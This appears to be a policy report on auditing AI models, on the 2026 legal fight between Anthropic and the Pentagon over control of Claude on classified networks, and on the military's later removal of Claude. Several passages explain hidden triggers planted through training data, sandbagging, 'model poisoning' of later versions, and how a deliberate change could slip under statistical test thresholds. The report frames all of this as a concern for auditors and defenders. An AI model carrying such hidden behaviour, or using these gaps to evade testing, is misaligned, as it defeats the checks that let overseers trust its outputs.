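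The case for fine-tuning has held up well in later experiments, since training was the only method that reliably removed the underperformance in the UK exercise. The auditors who found the concealed aim in Anthropic's model had its training data, and METR could not have assessed the company's research without internal records. The case for studying a model's internal workings is weaker so far. In *AuditBench* the best black-box tools beat every white-box tool, and in *Pando* the gains from studying internal workings were small.

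Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but an auditor could indeed learn nothing about the company's monitoring from a copy of the finished weights.

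The access an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to know. Black-box access is enough to count the disabilities a model leaves out of summaries, and inspecting the weights would not improve the count. Black-box access cannot rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but no current white-box method can reliably do so either. The paper's title is right about the most demanding audits but too strong for most of what a public body needs to check.

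### What a small office gains from the weights

The auditors in the UK sandbagging exercise spent 240 person-hours on five models and misjudged three. In the same time, caseworkers who need 20 minutes per claim could read 720 claims in full and compare them with the model's summaries. An office with few specialists would usually learn more from checking the claims. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said of the evaluators at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

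But having the weights can improve this ordinary testing. An office that runs the model itself can test it as often as its machines allow, use formats that a supplier's API might block, and keep its test claims hidden from the supplier. It can also keep an exact copy of the version it used. If a claimant complains two years later that the summary left out her epilepsy, the office can run her file again on the same weights, with the same instructions and settings. An office that uses an API can do this only while the supplier still offers that version.

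Such a rerun would have settled much of the dispute in Houston, where nobody outside SAS could recalculate a teacher's score. A rerun is less exact for a language model, because its answers vary from run to run and can also change with small differences between machines. The office can run the file 100 times and count how often the model leaves out the epilepsy. That would show whether the omission was rare or common, but not why it happened.

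### What the weights cannot show without the training data

A model may do well on a public test because its training data contained the answers. The weights do not contain a list of the training documents, so an auditor can look for signs of memorised text but cannot look up whether a particular question was in the training data. Claims based on private tests partly avoid this problem.

The training data can also reveal a hidden trigger that would be very hard to find by testing. Suppose a model behaves normally unless a request contains a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years. An auditor with the weights can search more cleverly, but a failed search does not prove there is no trigger. If somebody planted the trigger through examples in the training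 data, an auditor with that data may find it by looking for odd phrases that recur with unusual answers.

CAISI could count the misleading political statements in DeepSeek's answers, but it could not tell from the counts whether the company had trained its models to make them or they came from Chinese websites in the training data. A ministry that only wants to avoid such statements can reject the model or train it further. If it wants to know whether the supplier intended them, it needs the training records, which most open-weight releases do not include.

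## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks: who could change it or switch it off

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks as a finished model, which the military and its contractors ran on machines that Anthropic could not access. This arrangement differed from both a service run by its supplier and a model that anyone can download. In early 2026, the two sides disagreed over what the military was allowed to use Claude for, and they spent months in court arguing about who could alter it or turn it off. Anthropic could not alter or turn off a copy already in use, and the government eventually stopped basing its case on the claim that Anthropic could. The government then argued about the next version, which only Anthropic could make.

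### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trained for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

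Like Anthropic's other customers, the military had to accept a usage policy, but its policy was looser. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting the model kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), from the federal appeals court in Washington, quotes his demand for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit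 lawful military applications".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He also argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, so a programme could be legal and still collect far more about Americans than anyone intended. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms or face either exclusion or an order to supply the department. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

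Hegseth announced the next day that he was having Anthropic designated a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a company from its contracts. On 3 March he signed two formal designations, each under a separate law. Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington, and both courts had to consider how Claude works after delivery.

### One version of Claude, from training to replacement

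The table follows a single version through its life on a classified network.

| Stage | Who can change the model | Who can examine it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Delivery and testing | Anthropic, by supplying a different model | The Pentagon and cloud providers, by testing its behaviour | The Pentagon, by refusing approval |
| Use in the enclave | Not Anthropic; the Pentagon and its contractors control the software around the weights | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon, or the contractor that runs the machines |
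| Replacement | Anthropic makes the new version | The Pentagon and cloud providers, by testing again | Anthropic can withhold it and the Pentagon can refuse it |

**Training.** Anthropic alone controlled this stage, which determines what a model can do and what it refuses to do. The commercial versions of Claude may refuse to handle classified material, so Anthropic trained the Gov models to accept it. In 2025 a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Government lawyers later cited this incident repeatedly, but Rita Lin, the judge in California, found nothing to suggest that the CDC had suspected malice or even negligence.

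Unlike a usage policy, a guardrail trained into the weights works without anyone at Anthropic enforcing it. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to compile a file on every American who attended a certain protest. The policy forbids this, but it is only a contract. The model might do the work anyway, and Anthropic, which cannot see the request, would not know. If Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such requests, the analyst would get a refusal even on a sealed network. This is why the government worried about what it could not see in the weights. According to Lawfare, it was concerned that undisclosed guardrails, reflecting the company's private view of morality, could endanger troops and civilians.

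**Delivery and testing.** Anthropic hands the finished model to the department or one of its main contractors. Before anyone uses it in operations, the cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with baselines and with what people would have answered. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback. At this stage the department has the most control over what it gets, because it can reject the model.

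Such tests catch crude faults much more easily than rare ones. If a new version wrongly refuses one request in twenty, 500 test prompts will almost certainly reveal it. Suppose instead that it refuses, or quietly gives a bad answer, once in every thousand requests of a certain kind:

chance that 500 tests miss the fault = 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The testers would need about 3,000 prompts of that kind for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the fault appears only in circumstances they didn't think to include, such as a war with a particular country, more prompts of the same kind will not reveal it.

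Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its own testing was inadequate. That was enough to decide the point in court, but experiments with planted faults are less reassuring. Auditors using the best tools in *AuditBench* found only 58% of hidden behaviours, even though they knew that every model had one. The government was right that nobody can fully inspect a large language model, but it also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other.

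**Use in the enclave.** A version's weights do not change after the department installs it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, says the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to modify or disable a running model. Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company therefore has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. It says it can influence how the military's models operate "only prior to operational deployment".

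Anthropic's position is much weaker than Microsoft's was in 2025, when Microsoft disabled an Israeli unit's subscriptions on its own machines. Microsoft could do that because it was the host, and in a secure enclave the host is whoever operates the enclave. If a contractor operates it, the contractor could presumably stop the model by shutting down the machines, whatever Anthropic wanted. The litigation was about Anthropic's powers and largely did not examine those of the hosts.

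The government disputed that Anthropic's influence ended at delivery. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, submitted a declaration describing ways the company could "continue to affect the functioning of its models" after delivery. Among other things, he pointed to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that only the department could let those engineers in, and that they would work under its supervision. So "no access" means no access without the department's permission. An engineer with permission could in principle do damage, as could any other contractor's employee, but the department can withdraw that permission.

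Michael had also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A model with fixed weights does not degrade in this way, but it can become outdated, for example if an enemy brings a new missile into service after the model's training ends. That is a reason to want new versions, but it does not involve interference by the supplier.

**Replacement.** Anthropic cannot patch the model's weights the way a software company patches a program. It trains a new model to replace the old one completely, and the department tests that model from the beginning before deciding whether to install it. The department can decline and keep using the old version, but any better model it takes from Anthropic will have gone through another round of training that the department did not see.

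### How the government's case changed

In a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought the military had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 17 March, in a declaration for the California court, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the department's use of Claude before or during an operation.

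If that had been true, it would have been an excellent reason to remove Claude at once. But in his next declaration to that court, a week later, Michael did not repeat the claim and discussed only the risk in updates. When both sides asked Lin for a final judgment, government lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They now described the threat as "model poisoning", arguing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and political judgements.

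This second theory is technically much sounder than the first, since Anthropic does control training and the military's tests might miss a subtle change. It also needs a reason to think the company would make such a change, and the government offered a few. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the red lines. In a conversation with a software contractor, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The government also cited the company's public statements, which Michael considered increasingly hostile.

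The telephone call is the most troubling of these, if Michael's account is accurate, because a commander would have had to reach the right person at a company in San Francisco during an attack. The model would have kept running whether or not anyone answered. It was the contract that would have held the commander back, so a better contract could have removed the problem. Anthropic denied wanting any such role and said it had offered contract language giving up any veto over operations. On the executive's question, Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

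The government's appeal brief defended the risk designation without relying on a back door. *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026) summarises the brief's argument as a combination of opaque, fast-changing models and a breakdown of trust between the two sides. Since every large language model is opaque, the argument depends almost entirely on the breakdown of trust. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have signed whatever the department wanted and then quietly corrupted the model. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because a company could object openly, lose the argument and then turn to sabotage. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had attempted or planned sabotage.

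It is also hard to see how the clause the department wanted would have protected it. Permission for all lawful uses gives the military a right to ask the model for anything legal, but it does not make the weights easier to inspect, prevent a poisoned update or remove a refusal that Anthropic has trained in. Yet government lawyers told the California court in March that Anthropic would not have been designated if it had accepted the clause. They later described a risk that existed whatever the contract said. The two positions are consistent only if the refusal to sign was the evidence of bad intent.

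According to Wiley Connect, the Justice Department told Lin that the designation before her would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. If the Pentagon feared a poisoned model, code written by that model would be an obvious concern. The Pentagon could still have used other means to forbid the practice.

### Two laws and two rulings

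The legal question in both courts was whether Anthropic's conduct and its control over future models made it a "supply-chain risk" as Congress had defined the term. Neither court had to decide whether the military should buy Claude, and Anthropic accepted throughout that the department could choose another supplier.

The law at issue in California, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, for instance by maliciously adding an unwanted function. The D.C. Circuit had to apply a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which refers to any person rather than an adversary and includes extracting data and otherwise manipulating a product. Anthropic argued that Congress had in mind companies such as Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and the Chinese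 telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic knew of only one earlier public use of the Act, against a Swiss company with ties to the Kremlin.

#### California: an open refusal is not sabotage

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, and a supplier that openly insists on its terms is not acting covertly. She wrote that many companies that sell software to the military could try to hide an unwanted function in an update, so being able to do so did not set Anthropic apart. That left only the department's distrust, and if distrust were enough, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult.

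Lin also thought the government's behaviour did not fit its stated fears. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in several sensitive areas. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

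The department also skipped safeguards in its own rules. The rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead. The department also kept no record of which milder measures it considered. These lapses matter to the technical dispute as well as the legal one, because Anthropic could have explained before the designation that it had no access to deployed models.

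Lin dealt with future versions more briefly. She reasoned that the department decides when to install a new model, so a worry about models that did not yet exist was neither an emergency nor a reason to deny Anthropic a hearing. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief on the department's side in Washington, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a fair reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not show that the current one is likely to commit sabotage.

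#### Washington: the military needs the next version

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the department from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case went on. The judges did not want to force the military to keep working with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. They also noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. They told both sides to explain whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered".

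Anthropic gave its answer about static models and the missing kill switch two weeks later. The government filed its brief on 6 May, and on 12 May it filed a letter updating statements in the brief and a declaration. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

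The court decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 192 F.4th 537, on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central holding, that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in "the continued integration of Claude" into its systems. The majority did not think static weights resolved the concern, because the military cannot rely on a frozen model. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority saw balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's job.

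Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Clearinghouse's summary describes her as arguing that it did, but that would have been a reason to join the majority.

The word "continued" helps explain why two courts reached opposite results about the same technology. Lin mainly considered what Anthropic could do to the Claude that the military already had, and treated later versions as ones the department could refuse. The majority in Washington considered a relationship in which new versions would keep arriving. The majority was more realistic on the technical point, since a military that buys an advanced model expects newer versions. But it does not follow that a supplier that argues publicly about its contract may "sabotage" or "manipulate" those versions. The majority relied heavily on deference to the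 secretary to reach that conclusion, and Lin's account of his department's shifting explanations is a good reason to defer to him less.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with defence contractors' other customers. The designation under the 2018 Act still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own contracts, including those where Anthropic would be a subcontractor.

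On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

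### What control over the next version gives a supplier

A supplier that cannot change the installed copy of its model can still withhold the next version, train that version to refuse more requests, or leave a fault in the current one unfixed. The department will have this technical problem with any closed model, whatever the full court decides.

How much this matters depends on the work. A model that summarises supply records well in March will probably do it equally well in December. But the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that models became much better at breaking into networks during 2026, so a military that had frozen its model early in the year would soon have been defending its networks with a much weaker tool than its attackers could use. The majority was right about frozen models, at least for cyber defence.

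The supplier's power also depends on its rivals. If another company's model can do the job, Anthropic can force the department to migrate but cannot deprive it of the capability. Hegseth said in February that he had many other suppliers to choose from. But each of them would also control its own future versions, even under a more accommodating contract. A supplier that accepts every lawful use today can later be bought, change its management or come to object to some uses, and the department would still depend on it for the next model.

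An unwelcome change is also hardest to spot during an upgrade. By the rule of thumb given earlier, if 30 of 1,000 test results change, a net loss of about 11 cases is enough to cause concern. But a new version is a different model, so 300 results might change for innocent reasons. The threshold then rises to 1.96 × √300, or about 34 cases. A deliberate change that spoiled 20 answers would fall below that threshold, and the new version's improvements elsewhere might more than offset the loss in the total score.

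The department can reduce the risk by having specialists read each case that got worse, rather than looking at the total, and write new tests around any pattern, such as a run of poor answers about one country or one type of weapon. The specialists need to know the military work as well as the technology. The department would still need them if it had access to the weights, but if it could also retrain the model, it could try to remove an unwanted refusal itself instead of asking Anthropic to.

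Contracts can help with some of the remaining problems. Anthropic listed several milder measures that Hegseth could have taken, including acceptance criteria for each model, operational controls for particular missions, and contract clauses restricting contractors' use of Claude in sensitive work. A clause requiring the supplier to disclose changes to the guardrails trained into a model would address the government's concern more directly than "any lawful use" does, although a supplier intent on deception would break it. The most useful right may be to keep running the old version, with the supplier's support, until the new one has passed the department's tests. The department could then reject a bad update and still have a model to use.

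## Removing Claude from the US military, February to October 2026

When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the military still had a working copy of Claude but no substitute ready on its classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that Claude was the only model available there, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran only on unclassified systems. The military took about seven months to replace Claude, and used it in a war with Iran for part of that time.

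### Three deadlines

PBS reported that President Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude because it was already embedded in military platforms. Hegseth also gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told military leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Companies also had 180 days to stop using Claude on Pentagon contracts.

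Davies reset the deadline on 2 April with a nearly identical memo, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) made public in July. The new memo no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Rita Lin's injunction against the government also took effect on 2 April, which probably explains why Davies reissued the order and dropped the phrase.

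The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Measured to that date, the removal missed all three deadlines:

| Instruction | Deadline | Days from instruction to 5 October | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February, six months | 27 August | 220 | 39 |
| 6 March, 180 days | 2 September | 213 | 33 |
| 2 April, 180 days | 29 September | 186 | 6 |

The last use may have come some days before the report, so the department may have met its final deadline.

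Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own order, which was less than a page long, 49 days after the April memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July, 98 days after the memo, though some of them had heard earlier. The laboratory gave contractors until 1 August to find every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them.

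The search for a replacement started much faster. The Pentagon began testing other models in early March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk (The Star, *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, 2026). On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, among them.

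On 10 September Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the work had moved and expected to finish by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests.

### When Claude left Maven

Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, was the best-known military use of Claude. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but the BBC's sources said Maven used Claude until late September.

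Both accounts could be true if Palantir had switched most users to another model by the summer while a few units kept workflows that still called Claude. Michael had an interest in describing a quick exit, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. The late finish fits the BBC's account a little better. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, but those could have been systems other than Maven. Maven's logs could settle the question if they record which model answered each request, and the department could publish the date of Claude's last response without revealing anything about its targets.

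### What has to change besides the model

Installing a different model is the easy part of replacing Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models", and reports that the swap takes minutes. The system then sends its requests to a new file of weights, but whether the answers are useful depends on everything people have built around the old model.

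**Prompts and workflows.** A workflow is a chain of automated steps, some of which call the model. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to sources cited in Air Force Times (2026). Prompts that work well on one model can work badly on another, because developers adjust them by trial and error to suit a particular model.

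Small losses add up along a chain. Suppose a workflow has eight steps, and the old model gets each one right 99.5% of the time after months of adjustment. A new model that gets each step right 98% of the time looks almost as good:

old model, all eight steps right = 0.995⁸ ≈ 96%

new model, all eight steps right = 0.98⁸ ≈ 85%

The workflow would fail nearly four times as often until somebody rewrote its prompts.

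Replacing the model can disrupt the software connected to it. For example, a mapping program may need coordinates in one format. If the new model writes them differently or adds a sentence before them, the program may reject the answer, or accept it and mark the wrong place.

**Security approvals.** Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. At that pace, the replacements would have been ready between March and September 2027. The department was much faster. Putting a new model into an already approved platform may take less time than Saunders thought. The department may also have shortened its reviews, saving time by accepting more risk. Approval was slow even for unclassified work. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, in early July (Konkel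 and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

The department's earlier tests measured how well Claude performed, which is almost no guide to how well Grok will perform. The test questions are still useful, but only if people worked out the correct answers and recorded them. If the testers use Claude's old answers as the standard, they will mark Grok wrong whenever it correctly answers a question that Claude got wrong.

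A contractor can depend on Claude without knowing it, because its software may call another firm's product that calls Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, pointed out that contractors would also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Contractors had to certify that they complied, so one that overlooked such a dependency or such code could make a false statement to the government.

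People who use a model every day learn where it goes wrong. An analyst may know that Claude confuses two units with similar names, and check every mention of them. If the new model gets the units right but misreads dates, the analyst will go on checking the names and miss the dates. Analysts with the most experience of Claude would have the most habits to change. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that early in the change there would be "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias," people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

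By Kahn's account, Claude should have been manageable to remove, because it sat on top of existing software, worked much like a chatbot and had no connection to weapons. Reuters' sources described a harder task, because developers had built agents on Claude to search vast amounts of data and would lose them. Both accounts date from March and probably apply to different users. Someone who asks a chatbot for summaries can switch to another the same day, without the rebuilding that a developer with 20 agents would face.

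Some users resisted. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows on Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Waiting for a settlement would have failed at the Pentagon, because the appeals court upheld its ban on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Staff who complied could stop using Claude on the day they were told to, but their work became slower. An official said that these colleagues were doing some of Claude's data work by hand in Microsoft Excel.

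### How good the replacements were

In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

Both men may have been right, because the models changed in the six months between their statements. Michael was also probably comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old Claude, since the department had little reason to install new versions of a product it was removing. He gave no test scores. Users can easily judge speed and popularity, but an analyst may like a quick, confident summary without realizing that it leaves something out.

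The trials of replacement models had the same weakness. The Pentagon wanted to know which models 25 "power users" preferred. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as the candidates. If 25 people chose between two equally good models, chance alone would often produce a split of 15 to 10. At least 18 would have to choose the same model for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Even a vote of 25 to 0 would show only which model the users liked. To find out which one made fewer mistakes, the department would have to check the models' answers against intelligence reports that analysts had read in full.

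One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's setup for the difference. GenAI.mil had no API access, could not build agents and could not work inside an email inbox. Those limits would have slowed Claude too, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

### Keeping Claude during the phase-out

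The Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk but was still running its model in a war. It could do so because the installed copy ran without Anthropic's help. The department needed the company mainly for repairs and new versions, and it could go without either for a few months. Amodei said in early March that the two sides had been discussing continued service or a smooth transition (Toropin, 2026).

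The Pentagon missed its own deadlines by up to 39 days, and nothing stopped working. The customers who lost Anthropic's newest models in June had no such extra time. When a copy of a model's weights is on machines the supplier doesn't control, even if the copy is sealed, a government has time to stop using the model.

Davies also allowed exemptions beyond the deadline, which only she could grant. To get one, a unit had to show that the work was critical to national security and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for reducing the risk.

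The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, used Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model for cybersecurity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the NSA could still use Anthropic's products despite the ban. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own networks would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. It is unclear whether the NSA had stopped using Mythos by October.

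This exception weakens the case for the ban more than the missed deadlines do. If the department had really feared that Anthropic would corrupt its models, the NSA would have been one of the most dangerous places to leave one. The officials who approved the exception evidently thought losing Mythos was more dangerous than keeping it.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

In February Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The 1950 law lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. Threatening to use it on Anthropic implied that the military could not do without Claude, but Hegseth was also threatening to exclude the company, which implied that Claude was too risky to keep. He chose to exclude it.

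The Act would have been poorly suited to removing two conditions on the use of a model he already had. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its terms, and that it did not supply a version of Claude trained without certain refusals. The government could have replied that the policy was a political condition rather than a commercial one, and that Anthropic already made special versions for national security customers, but no court had to decide the question.

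Even if the government had won, Anthropic's own engineers would have had to train a model that no longer refused certain requests, and the department would have had to judge the result by testing it. Compliance would have been harder to check than with an order for 1,000 ventilators, which an inspector can count and switch on. Compelling an unwilling company to do this work would also have increased the risk of secret tampering that the government later described in court.

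An order under the Act to hand over a readable copy of the weights, with permission to alter them, would have been more useful than an order to retrain the model, but it would probably have been harder to defend in court.

### One supplier or several

Michael said in September that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, the whole military would have been stuck with it. He had earlier described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

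A presidential memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, made it official policy to use several AI suppliers. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* quotes its call for "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The memorandum also requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a system that the military relies on. The White House blamed the Biden administration's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies".

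NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). This works against the aim of having many suppliers, since each company that insists on a limit leaves one fewer. The president allowed for waivers, and Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) connects them with the NSA's use of Mythos. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the government would still have to write the policy into each contract.

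Having a second model in place makes it easier to stop using the first, as the State Department's quick switch showed. The Pentagon had more sensitive and complicated work, but it also lost time finding, approving and connecting substitutes that it could have had ready.

Having several suppliers protects a government well against problems that affect one company at a time. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of becoming unusable in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing all three that year is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If there is also a 5% chance of an event that removes every supplier at once, the total rises to about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the shared event, so signing a fourth supplier would hardly change it.

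The department could find it harder to replace a model if several companies refused the same work. According to Scientific American, OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. The companies hire from the same pool of engineers, many of whom have similar objections to military work. If every model reaches analysts through Palantir's Maven software, the department will also depend on Palantir whichever models it uses, and Palantir would probably be much harder to replace than Claude was.

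Closed weights also limit the benefit because the department cannot fix the models itself. If one company's update refuses too many requests, the department can send the work to another company, but if all the updates have the same weakness, it has to ask the companies to fix it. NSPM-11 does not help much, because it bans disabling the current model but does not require anyone to deliver a better one.

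An analyst with access to several closed models, rather than one, can send the same report to three of them and look closely wherever their summaries disagree. This can catch a fault, or even deliberate tampering, in one model without access to anyone's weights. It works less well for mistakes that all three make, which are likely if the companies trained them on much of the same text.

Keeping several models available also costs money every month, because a spare is only ready if somebody has recently run the workflows on it and corrected the prompts. A unit with 200 workflows and three models has 600 combinations to maintain, and will be tempted to maintain only the 200 it uses. A few years later, it could have contracts with several companies but again depend on one. Having several suppliers also helps little if one is far ahead, as NSA officials thought Anthropic was in cybersecurity.

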